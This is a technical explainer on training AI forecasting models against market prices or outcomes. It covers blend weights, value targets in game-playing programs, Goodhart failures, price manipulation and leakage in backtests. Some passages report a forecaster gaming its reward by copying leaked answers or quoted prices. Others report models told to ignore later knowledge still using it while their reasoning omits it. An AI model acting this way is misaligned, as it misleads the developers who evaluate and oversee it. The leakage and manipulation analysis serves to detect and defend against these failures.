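Lowering the weight on the price over time makes sense if the outcome's noise shrinks faster than the price's errors. For a deal with an 85% chance of success, the outcome's variance is 0.13, and at 98% it is 0.02. If the price's errors stayed the same, the best weight would fall from 0.30 to 0.06. If those errors also shrank, the weight would need to fall less or not at all. The choice matters little near the end because the price and the outcome are usually close by then.

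The schedule must not depend on when the event resolved. Halawi and colleagues point out that a question like "Will this happen by June?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Counting back from the resolution date would therefore give yes questions a lower price weight than no questions on the same forecast date.

For example, suppose the true probability and the price are both 0.50, and the schedule gives the price a weight of 0.1 on questions that resolve yes and 0.3 on those that resolve no. The labels are 0.95 and 0.15, which average 0.55 instead of 0.50. A developer can avoid this bias by measuring the time left until the question's deadline or, for a merger, until the closing date the company expected at the time of the forecast.

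### Learning from later predictions

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, trains each prediction partly on the predictions that follow it. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position in a game, moves into one from which players lose 90% of the time, and then wins by luck. Training on the result would label the unfamiliar position a win, while training on the next prediction would give it a 10% chance of winning, which is probably closer to the truth.

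A setting called λ controls the mix. At 1 the target is only the final result, and at 0 it is only the next prediction. In between, the weight on the result shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back from the end. With λ at 0.7, the target for the last prediction is the result alone, and the result has a weight of 0.49 in the target for the prediction two steps earlier. The result counts for more as the end approaches, much as in the merger schedule.

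Sutton tested different values of λ on a simple random walk. A marker starts in the middle of a row of seven positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The task is to predict the chance that it finishes at the right end, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 5/6 depending on its position. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained on each set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing.

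The error was highest when the method learned only from results and lowest when it learned only from the next prediction. A corrected graph in the *Erratum* to Sutton's paper shows errors between roughly 0.19 and 0.25. When Sutton used each training set only once, the best λ was near 0.3. Learning only from the next prediction was then too slow, because a result at first changes only the prediction for the last position before the end.

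The random walk suits this method because the marker's future depends only on its current position. Sutton gives a counterexample in which a position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when the player reaches it from one particular earlier position. Training the earlier prediction toward the later one then makes it less accurate, just as training toward a market price does when traders have overlooked a filing that the model can read.

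In Sutton's experiment, the later predictions also improve as the learner trains, so much of their initial error disappears. Training a forecaster on a market price does not make the price more accurate. The experiment therefore supports using later estimates to reduce noise, but not putting the same high weight on a biased price.

### Game results and search evaluations

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns by playing against itself. Its value network estimates the result from each position. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes how AlphaZero waits until a game ends and then gives every position in it the same final result as a target. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that having few independent results can slow the value network's training. A forecaster has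 the same problem when it trains on many dates from one event.

The program also evaluates each position by searching through possible continuations. This evaluation averages over many continuations, so it is steadier than a single game result, but it includes the network's errors. *A0C* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) describes the game result as an unbiased but high-variance target and replaces it with a search evaluation.

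In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers compared training on the game result with training on three search-based targets, in Connect-Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough. The three targets were the average evaluation from the search, the evaluation after the most-searched move, and the evaluation at the end of the most-searched line of play. All three led to faster learning and stronger final play than the game result did, and they differed little from one another.

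The advantage may be smaller for real events. AlphaZero makes some random moves during training, so the game result is a biased estimate of how the program will perform when it plays its best moves. A correctly recorded event outcome doesn't have this bias. The experiment also replaced the result entirely instead of testing mixtures.

In a small grid puzzle, Willemsen and colleagues found that training on either the average search evaluation or the game result did not lead to the best route, even after 40,000 games. Only the target from the end of the most-searched line succeeded. Lasting bias was the obstacle in this puzzle, but they suggest that noise may matter more in the board games, where limited computing power keeps the program far from perfect play.

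Developers of chess programs have used blended targets. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, Cyanogenoid (2018), a developer of Leela Chess Zero, recommends training on the search evaluation as well as the game result. The article reports an earlier finding from Oracle that an equal average of the two may be a good choice. Including the result helps prevent the network from reinforcing its own mistakes and corrects for consequences that the search doesn't reach.

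Cyanogenoid also trained small student networks to match the outputs of teacher networks on a fixed set of chess games. When the teacher was larger, the student's final error in predicting results was about halfway between the teacher's error and that of a small network trained without a teacher. A teacher of the same size sped up early training but didn't clearly improve the student's final performance. For a new network, Cyanogenoid suggests starting with a strong teacher and gradually phasing it out so that the network can unlearn the teacher's mistakes.

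Stockfish, another chess program, relied more on the proxy. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, its neural network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network made the program more than 80 Elo points stronger than it was with its handcrafted evaluation, equivalent to scoring about 61% against the older version. Later training software mixes evaluations and game results in a proportion set by a parameter λ. According to a contributor to *Stockfish NNUE style*, a forum discussion, a λ of 1 uses only the evaluation, and lower values give more weight to the game result. A higher λ therefore gives the proxy more weight, as with the blend weight w but unlike Sutton's λ.

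None of these chess sources compares a range of mixtures. In *Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm*, Clausen, Reichhuber and colleagues mention a proposal to mix the game result with the search average, which would reduce the influence of a few bad moves late in a game. They did not vary that mix, but when a position was repeated, they tried giving its newest target a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and chose 0.8. The older targets came from earlier versions of the program, so this choice concerns outdated labels more than noisy ones.

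### Choosing the weight

No published experiment establishes a generally good value of w, so developers have to find one for each dataset. The best-weight formula, w* = R/(R + s² + nb²), gives a starting point. R, the variance of the outcome, is roughly the average of m(1 − m) over the training questions. Small price changes without news give a rough estimate of the price noise s, and a calibration table made after recalibration helps to estimate the remaining bias b. The number of comparable questions, n, is largely a guess.

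Suppose R is 0.15 and both b and s are 0.03. The formula gives a weight of 0.77 for 50 comparable questions, 0.45 for 200 and 0.14 for 1,000. Such a wide range means that the developer should test several weights:

1. Set aside later questions for choosing the weight and another later set for the final test. If the labels use later prices, check that those prices do not cross a split, as the section on leakage explains.
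2. Train the same model with w at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, keeping everything else fixed.
3. Score every model on the held-out outcomes, using an ordinary Brier or log score.
4. Repeat the best few runs with different random seeds, then choose a weight and evaluate it once on the final test set.

A finer grid of weights rarely helps, because weights near the best one give almost the same error. Small differences are also hard to detect. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 3 points on events with a probability near 30%, it takes about 3,000 independent questions for a Brier improvement of 0.001 to reach two standard errors. When several weights score about equally, a lower weight on the market price is safer because it passes on less of the market's bias.

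The developer should never choose w by scoring models on the blended target. Suppose the true probability is always 0.30 and the price is always 0.35. A model that forecasts 0.30 has an expected Brier score of 0.2100 against outcomes, better than the 0.2125 for a model that copies the price. Against an equal blend, the two models tie, and against any blend with more weight on the price, the model that copies the price scores better. Scoring each model on its own training target is worse still. The model that copies the price then gets a perfect score merely because its target has no noise.

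Two extra runs can show whether the price itself is useful. The first replaces each price with the share of training questions that resolved yes, at the same blend weight. If that model does as well as the one trained with prices, the benefit comes from softer labels. The second recalibrates the model trained only on outcomes, using a separate set of earlier resolved questions. If the recalibrated model does as well as the one trained with prices, the developer can improve calibration without passing on the market's errors.

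The weight needs rechecking whenever the dataset grows. In the example above, going from 200 to 400 comparable questions lowers the best weight from 0.45 to 0.29. With more resolved questions, the developer can also find that the bias is larger than first assumed. Doubling the bias has nearly the same effect as quadrupling the number of questions, because the formula multiplies n by the square of b. If the bias turned out to be 6 points instead of 3, the best weight for 200 questions would fall from 0.45 to 0.17.

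## How optimising against a price goes wrong

A model can match market prices closely and still forecast events badly. The four forms of Goodhart's law from the first section cover most of the ways this happens. Traders can all make the same mistake, prices can stop reflecting probabilities in unusual markets, the model's own trades can move the price, and manipulators can distort it. Training on outcomes avoids some of these problems, but outcomes can also be the wrong target.

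### Regressional: learning the market's errors

Random errors in prices average out over similar questions, but a model trained on prices learns the errors that those questions share (see the section on blend weights).

Kalshi's odds may have underestimated underdogs in competitive US primary elections in 2026. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, compared the odds on the day before the vote with the results of 645 contests. In the races it classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than the odds implied, according to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026). At that rate, an underdog priced at 20% would win 26% of the time, but a model trained on the prices would learn to forecast 20%. This is one analysis by an advocacy group, and the result could depend on which races it counted as competitive.

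You can recognise this failure when the model's score against prices keeps improving during training while its score against outcomes stalls or worsens. The model's calibration table also shows errors in the same direction as the market's.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because a developer who knows how the proxy tends to err can correct for it. Recalibration corrects prices this way, and a lower blend weight limits the effect of any remaining error. But the correction has to fit the questions. Le's estimate for Kalshi's political contracts, based on prices two days to a month before closing, would turn a price of 20% into about 7%. If the watchdog's figures are right, applying the same correction on the eve of a competitive primary would move the label in the wrong direction.

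### Can a model trained only on prices beat the market?

Lee and colleagues argue that it is hard to beat market prices with a model trained only on them. Whether the model can do so depends on four quantities from the section on blend weights: the price's bias b, the variance s² of its random noise, the variance V that comes from the traders' extra information, and the uncertainty R that remains even for the traders.

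Suppose the bias depends only on the model's input, and training works perfectly, so that the model forecasts the average price for each input. The expected Brier scores are then

market: R + b² + s²
model: R + b² + V.

The model beats the market when s², its gain from averaging away the noise in individual prices, is larger than V, its loss from not knowing what the traders know. Any bias that the traders share appears in both the model's score and the market's, so the model can't gain anything from it.

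If the noise in the price is typically five points and the traders' extra information typically moves the probability by three, the model's score is better than the market's by 0.0016. If their information moves it by ten points, the model's score is worse by 0.0075. The model can therefore beat the market, but only slightly. With five points of noise, the gain can't exceed 0.0025. For comparison, the best outcome-trained model in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues trailed Polymarket by 0.039.

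A model trained on prices is most likely to beat the market when prices are noisy and nearly all the relevant information is public. To beat it by more, the model would have to use evidence that traders overlook, which training on prices teaches it to ignore. The formula doesn't account for the model's earlier knowledge, some of which may remain after light training. A model that sees the current price can copy it, as the section on testing against the price discusses.

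### Extremal: thin markets and tail probabilities

Large, rare errors do more damage than frequent small ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is weak if the errors are normally distributed, but if very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest proxy values can correspond to lower values of the goal.

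Suppose 1,000 contracts have true probabilities spread evenly between 1% and 10%, and nearly all their prices are within a point of the truth. But in ten thin markets, stray bets have left events with a 1% chance priced at 30%. Someone who picks the ten contracts with the highest prices gets these ten events, while ten random picks would have an average chance of 5.5%. These prices also have a large influence on training, because the Brier score's gradient with respect to the forecast is 29 times as large when the label is 29 points away as when it is one point away.

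Developers face this risk when they run out of questions from busy markets and add questions from thinly traded ones. Users face it when they ask a model to rank hundreds of options and act on the highest forecast.

Prices can also stop tracking probabilities near 0 and 1. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar failure in a wind gauge, which reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. On an exchange with a minimum price of one cent, no Yes contract can show a probability below 1%. If the true probability is 0.1%, a label set at that minimum is ten times too high. This error adds only about 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, but an insurer who used the 1% forecast to price a $1 million loss would charge $10,000 instead of $1,000.

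In a calibration table split by price and trading volume, the problem appears as large gaps in the outer price bands or the thinnest markets, even when the overall average looks good. The developer can then drop those prices, give them less weight, or replace the last price with the day's median, which a brief stray bet doesn't move.

Trading volume doesn't reliably show which markets are thin, because wash trading inflates it. Fortune (2025) reported that Columbia University researchers estimated wash trades at around 60% of Polymarket's trading in December 2024, 5% the following May and 20% in early October. Dropping extreme prices leaves the model to learn about rare events from outcomes alone, which takes many events. Even with 1,000 independent events that each have a 1% chance, the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, almost a third of the probability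 itself.

### Causal: forecasts that move their own labels

An intervention can improve a metric without advancing the goal it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises grades by changing them in the register. The same thing happens when a forecasting system or its customers trade, and the system's developer later uses the resulting price as a label.

Suppose the true probability and the original price are both 0.60, but the model forecasts 0.70 and buys. If its trades close three quarters of the gap between the price and its forecast, the price rises to 0.675. Retraining the model with that price as the label reduces its error from 10 points to 7.5. After two more rounds of trading and retraining, the error is 4.2 points. If the trades closed the whole gap, the label would always equal the forecast and the error would never shrink.

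Outcomes break this loop because the trades don't change the event. If trading closes a share k of the gap and the blend gives the price weight w, each round multiplies the error by wk. With an equal blend in the example, the error falls from 10 points to 3.75 after one round and 1.4 after two.

If a price moves towards the model's forecast after the model trades, then drifts back, the trade itself may have moved the price. A developer can measure this effect by withholding trades on a random set of questions and comparing their prices with those of the other questions. Recording the label before trading avoids the problem for same-day prices, but a forward-shifted price comes after the trade by design. The developer can exclude markets in which its own system traded, but may not know where its customers traded.

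### When other models set the price

A developer who trains on market prices may be training on other models' forecasts, even if it never trades. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 in 2024, compared with 0.096 for superforecasters, the best human forecasters (lower is better). The Hindustan Times reports that by July 2026, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that no AI had won before.

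Some of these systems are already used for trading. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, bets on Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the price, and its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September. Mantic's co-founder told AFP that customers use the company's forecasts to make trading decisions and that the effect on markets is probably still small. A founder of Preseen, a rival company, expects AI systems to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

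A model that forecasts well does not necessarily make prices more accurate. In *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no agent in the stock market with a significant alpha, the return that remains after accounting for exposure to the market. A simple trend-following rule made more than every agent. Traders that keep losing money have less of it to move prices with, unless new users keep funding them.

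When thousands of people make independent mistakes, many of those mistakes cancel out in the market price. AI traders could add errors that don't cancel, because agents built on the same model are likely to share some mistakes, even when their users give them different instructions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded crypto tokens with their users' money for 21 days. Users gave their agents different instructions, but all the agents ran on Qwen3-235B. If the errors of any two agents had a correlation of 0.5, averaging across all 3,505 would only reduce the typical error to 71% of a single agent's.

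The errors in such prices would come more from shared bias and less from random noise. The traders would also have less information that the model lacks, since they would read much of the same news. A model trained on these prices could then come very close to the market's accuracy while repeating its mistakes.

A developer can look for shared errors by running several public models on resolved questions and checking whether their forecasts miss in the same direction as the price. The main remedy is to give outcomes more weight in training. Another is to use prices from before AI systems traded heavily, but the model may remember how those older events turned out.

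### Adversarial: how long a manipulated price lasts

People may distort a price to make a candidate look popular, to profit from other traders' reactions or to influence an AI system. Lee and colleagues warn that attackers could set up deliberately biased markets, expecting developers to train on them.

The best evidence on how long a price distortion lasts comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups, raising the price by five points in one, lowering it by five in another and leaving the third alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

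Busier markets recovered faster, as did those with a matching question on Metaculus, where traders could find a second estimate.

| Type of market | Gap remaining after a week, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching question on Metaculus | 5.3 |
| No matching question | 7.7 |
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 |
| Less trading in the previous 24 hours | 8.1 |
| More traders | 6.7 |
| Fewer traders | 8.3 |

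Traders could donate Manifold's currency to charity but not exchange it for dollars, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets with a currency redeemable for dollars. Prices again recovered only partly. Moving all 110 prices by four points cost $1,729, so a modest budget could bias hundreds of labels in small markets.

Large markets may recover much faster. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026) reports Kalshi's claim that a trader who bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary moved the odds for only nine seconds. The company also says its markets barely reacted to fake election polls that news outlets and a mayor's campaign repeated. Kalshi has an interest in this conclusion, and the nine-second figure comes from a single market.

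The size of the price change may also matter. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their small changes lasted because the new prices still looked plausible, while a very large change might persuade nobody. In their model, manipulation persists when traders revise their beliefs towards the price. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, similarly find in simulations that a rich trader with a biased view moves the price further, and for longer, when others follow the price or learn slowly.

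A price jump without news is a sign of manipulation, especially if it doesn't appear on other exchanges, but an informed trader can cause the same pattern. In 2024 a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket, and Trump won. KJZZ's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that campaign staff have used private polls to bet on their own candidates. This breaks the exchanges' rules, but it can make the price more accurate.

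Averaging the price over time protects against brief manipulation. A ten-point distortion that lasts nine seconds changes a 24-hour average by a thousandth of a point. The average should weight each moment equally, because a volume-weighted average would give the manipulator's own large trades the most influence. Neither kind of average removes a distortion that lasts for weeks. To detect one, the developer can compare prices across exchanges and discard those that differ, although traders on one exchange may be copying the other.

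### Outcomes as imperfect labels

Putting more weight on outcomes remedies most of these failures, but outcomes are proxies too, because a platform's rules may define an event differently from the people who rely on the forecast. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that the operation did not count as an invasion, as Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* notes. A model trained on that label learns how Polymarket interprets "invade", while a user may want to know the chance of military action. Including the full rules in the input helps, but traders who could read the rules still disputed this ruling.

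A platform can also record the wrong answer. Edelstein (2026) reports in *The Prediction Market That Couldn't Count Straight* that on December 22, 2025, Kalshi settled most of its contracts on how many games football teams would win that season, although the regular season ran until January 4. One trader had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games. They won 12, but Kalshi at first only refunded the bet. It paid the winners in full by January 7, after a complaint spread on social media. A developer who had downloaded the results in December could have trained on false labels.

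Even rare grading errors matter for extreme probabilities. If an event has true probability p and a share e of labels is randomly reversed, the average label becomes p + e(1 − 2p). With 2% of labels reversed, a true probability of 1% looks like about 3%, while a probability of 50% doesn't change. Kalshi's mistake was worse than random, because an early count of a team's wins can only be too low, so every error on a "more than" contract would be a yes graded as no.

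Developers can reduce these errors by waiting some weeks, downloading the results again and checking a sample against an independent source. They can also drop disputed questions, but this removes many borderline events and makes forecasting look easier than it is.

Traders can change the event that settles a contract. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract paid out if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of the five minutes than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the contract launched, large Bitcoin orders began to arrive in the last ten seconds of the five-minute periods. In the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods.

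Late news could also cause large orders and upsets, but Bitcoin's price partly reversed within ten seconds, which suggests temporary pressure. The strongest evidence of manipulation is the fall in profits after Polymarket began settling the contract on a 60-second average price. The wallets that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 over the 79 days after it. A developer can choose contracts that settle on averages, but only if the exchange offers them.

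### Forecasts that change the event

Performative prediction occurs when a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI system that forecasts a recession, alarms investors and so harms the economy. Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, told NPR that election markets could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It is unclear how often this happens, and Smart and colleagues describe the question of feedback between prediction markets and elections as unresolved.

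When a forecast strongly influences the outcome, a proper scoring rule no longer rewards honesty. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 0%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 100% because depositors flee, with the chance rising linearly in between. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting probability, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are less accurate, but both have a better (lower) expected score of 0.10.

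Ordinary calibration checks cannot detect forecasts that cause their own success, because those forecasts look accurate. To detect the effect, the developer would have to publish forecasts for a random set of questions, withhold them for the rest and compare the outcomes. During training, the developer can prevent forecasts from affecting events by using past questions or keeping the forecasts private. Public market prices may still have influenced the past outcomes, however, and the model's forecasts can influence events once people use them.

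### Better predictions, lower returns

Even with correct labels, a model can be trained on the wrong task. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. After supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model was more accurate than the original but earned less in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

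Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price movements. An investor who correctly predicts nine daily gains of 1% and then holds through a 12% fall is right 90% of the time but loses almost 4%. To fix this, the developer needs to score the model on the results of the decisions it will support, such as the return after costs and adjusted for risk. A better label or a different blend weight would not fix it.

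But profit is a much noisier reward than accuracy, so it is often easier to train the forecaster on probabilities and design the trading rule separately. Wang and colleagues tested several such rules on the same archived Polymarket forecasts. Betting $10 whenever the forecast exceeded the price lost 10.7%. Spreading the same total in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%, because the largest gaps were often the model's largest mistakes. This is another example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with the gap used as a proxy for how good a bet is.

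A third rule returned 15.9% by rejecting bets with stale data, low confidence or too little liquidity, and by limiting the size of the rest. That result comes from only 42 trades, some still unresolved. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, so a larger test could easily show a loss.

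## Checking inputs, labels and splits for leakage

Information from after the forecast date can legitimately be used to score a forecast, but it is leakage if it helps the model make the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts on March 1 whether a minister will resign by the end of the month, and she resigns on March 20. The developer can score the forecast against the outcome, which is labeled 1, or against a forward-shifted price from March 8. But the resignation is leaked if an article about it appears in the model's input, if the model learned about it from its original training data, or if a training question about it reveals the answer to a test question.

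Jajal and colleagues use an agent with full web access to study how each training deal turned out, and its analysis supplies the hindsight in their example reports. Separate agents, with no access to news feeds or the open web, prepare the model's inputs. Test deals get no hindsight analysis, so hindsight in the training reports can't inflate the test score.

Leaked answers in test questions make a model look better than it is. If one question in ten gives away its answer and the model forecasts it perfectly, a true Brier score of 0.20 becomes 0.18. That difference of 0.02 is about as large as the 0.021 gain from training on outcomes in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). When training questions leak their answers, the model earns its reward by finding them in the text, which doesn't help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

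### Pages that change after their date

Most developers test on resolved questions and use a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on about 390 Metaculus questions. They collected roughly 100 pages per question, with the filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model grade each page for later information. Google returned at least one page containing the answer for 41% of questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. They found four main causes:

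- Websites update old pages. A missile-tracking database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show current news. A 2016 article carried a link to a story about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.
- Dates are wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- An omission can give the answer away. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that there had been none by 2024.

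El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. Leakage would improve the score less in a typical backtest, because they chose questions for which Google had returned the answer and did not mix clean pages in with the leaky ones. About 46% of the pages for questions with a cutoff in 2021 or 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for 2025.

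Search results can leak later information even when every page is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Today's search engine ranks old pages by what has since become important, and a filter that checks pages one at a time cannot detect this leak.

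Reading each page removes many of the cruder leaks. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 300 questions under three conditions. The models scored 41 to 45 points out of 100 without search results, and 72 to 73 with results that had passed only a date filter. When a second language model also removed results containing later information, they scored 56 to 61. Leakage explains only part of this drop of 13 to 16 points, because the second filter also removed legitimate material such as schedules of future events. But the drop is larger than the 11-point range between the best and worst of the 27 model set-ups the paper compared, so a ranking of models means little if their developers filtered search results differently.

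After both filters, 1.37% of the remaining results contained later facts. The share of affected questions can be much higher, at about 13% if a model reads ten results per question and leaks are independent.

A frozen archive avoids edited pages. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question at the time of the forecast. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and its search tool compares each item's creation time with the forecast date. Even this archive may leak a little information about the future, because it includes only items with a voting score of at least 5, and some of those votes may have arrived after the forecast date.

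### Prices quoted in the text

When the target is a market price, an article that quotes the price contains the label, so a model can earn a nearly perfect reward by copying the number. When the target is the outcome, a quoted price from the forecast date is ordinary public information, but a later price is leakage.

A developer can misjudge what a model has learned even when the prices it sees are legitimate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may match human forecasters just by repeating forecasts it has read. Jajal and colleagues accept mentions of share prices in some of their documents because they compare their model directly with the market. A developer who wants forecasts independent of the market has to remove such passages.

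### What the model remembers

Developers usually test a model on events after its stated knowledge cutoff, but that date is approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. Officials had announced the meeting on November 8. The researchers could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed in October the possibility of a November meeting. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the test events. Using only events after the model's release is safer, provided nobody later adds facts to its system prompt.

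Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 470 questions, some of which had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. The models scored far better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of the difference.

The models' written reasoning did not expose the problem. With that instruction, 98.8% of the responses from models trained to reason at length did not mention later facts. Yet these models had a larger gap between earlier and later questions (0.097) than the others (0.067).

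This limits what a developer can achieve by penalising leaks in the reasoning. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades each stage of the forecaster's research and gives the worst reward, −1, to any stage that contains a leaked outcome, but it can penalise only what the forecaster writes down.

Training on outcomes also adds to the information stored in the model. If it is trained first on who won an election, it can infer who won the primaries. Training in date order, as Turtel and colleagues did, prevents this. But Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then has information up to shortly before each new question, so it trains only on short-range forecasts.

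### Questions that give away their answers

Someone could have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If a backtest in 2025 includes the question because it has resolved, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and they propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In practice, this means the question's deadline must have passed, even if it resolved earlier.

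Questions written from news articles have another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One generated question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model can guess from the detail that the answer is yes.

Paleka and colleagues measured such shortcuts by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the text of the questions alone. On one set of four-option questions generated from news, it chose the right answer up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes/no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it was right 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test needs little compute, so any developer can run it, and it is worth including dates and other data fields along with the question.

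Choosing questions by the quality of their evidence can also introduce bias. In *Hindcast*, a language model given the outcome scored how well the Reddit archive supported the winning side, and the test includes only markets with strong evidence. If this selection favoured markets where Reddit posts had supported the right answer, the archive will look more useful than it would for new questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, but part of that gain could come from the selection.

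Some questions are answered before their official resolution date. Ma and colleagues allowed search results up to the day before each recorded resolution, but a report of the result of a race in Monaco had already appeared by the cutoff for a question about it. Filtering by the recorded date can't fix this, because that date is too late.

### Labels that cross the split

A test set should contain events that the model has learned nothing about. Random splitting breaks this rule when it puts some markets on an event in the training set and others in the test set. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* gives the example of a 2025 football match with separate markets on a Paris Saint-Germain win, a Real Madrid win and a tie. A model that learns in training that Paris won can answer no to the other two.

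Forward-shifted prices can leak information across a split even when the training and test sets contain different events. Suppose the test period starts on February 1, and a training forecast from January 28 takes its label from the price seven days later. If a court blocks a large merger in the test set on February 2, the price of a similar deal in the training set may have fallen by February 4. The model then trains on a label that reflects the ruling, and its test forecasts for February 1 benefit from that information. A gap of at least seven days between the last training forecast and the first test forecast prevents this.

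Outcomes can cross the split date by much more. Jajal and colleagues split their deals by announcement date, at the end of January 2025. They report a median of 175 days to completion for US deals, so a deal announced in January would typically resolve in July, well inside the test period. The effect is probably small because, as Jajal and colleagues note, most mergers succeed or fail for reasons specific to the deal. But a change in competition policy would affect many deals at once. Under the strict rule, every price or resolution used in a training label must date from before the first test forecast.

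### A search filter and a data split in use

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search the web while forecasting 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Every search result passes through three layers before the model sees it:

1. A blocklist excludes prediction-market websites and their known copies.
2. A date filter drops pages published after the forecast date and deletes individual lines that mention later facts.
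3. Claude Haiku, a small language model, reads what is left along with the question and the forecast date, and decides whether to keep it. This catches undated pages and indirect clues.

Afifi and colleagues tried five models for the third layer on labelled examples, and only Haiku made no mistakes. The others tended to discard good evidence. Haiku was not given the outcome. This matters because a judge given the outcome may discard legitimate evidence that pointed to it.

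The filter can leave the model with little relevant evidence. For a question about whether Donald Trump would meet Iranian officials by June 30, 2026, the model tried to open a Wikipedia article and a think-tank page. The filter rejected both, and the model forecast from articles about the 2024 election campaign instead. Rejections can also leak information about the outcome. If the filter rejects pages about events that happened more often, a model could learn to raise its forecast after a rejection. A developer can check for this by testing whether the number of rejections predicts the outcome.

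Afifi and colleagues used only questions with forecast dates after the model's release, to keep it from remembering answers. All 265 test questions resolved after the last training question. The trained model's Brier score on them was 0.254, no better than answering 50% every time, which suggests that answers rarely leaked.

Afifi and colleagues picked forecast dates 7 to 90 days before each question resolved, instead of counting back from its deadline. This may be a weak point because, as with the blend-weight schedules discussed earlier, the dates can reveal which questions resolved early. For example, a forecast date 120 days before the deadline is possible only if the question resolved early.

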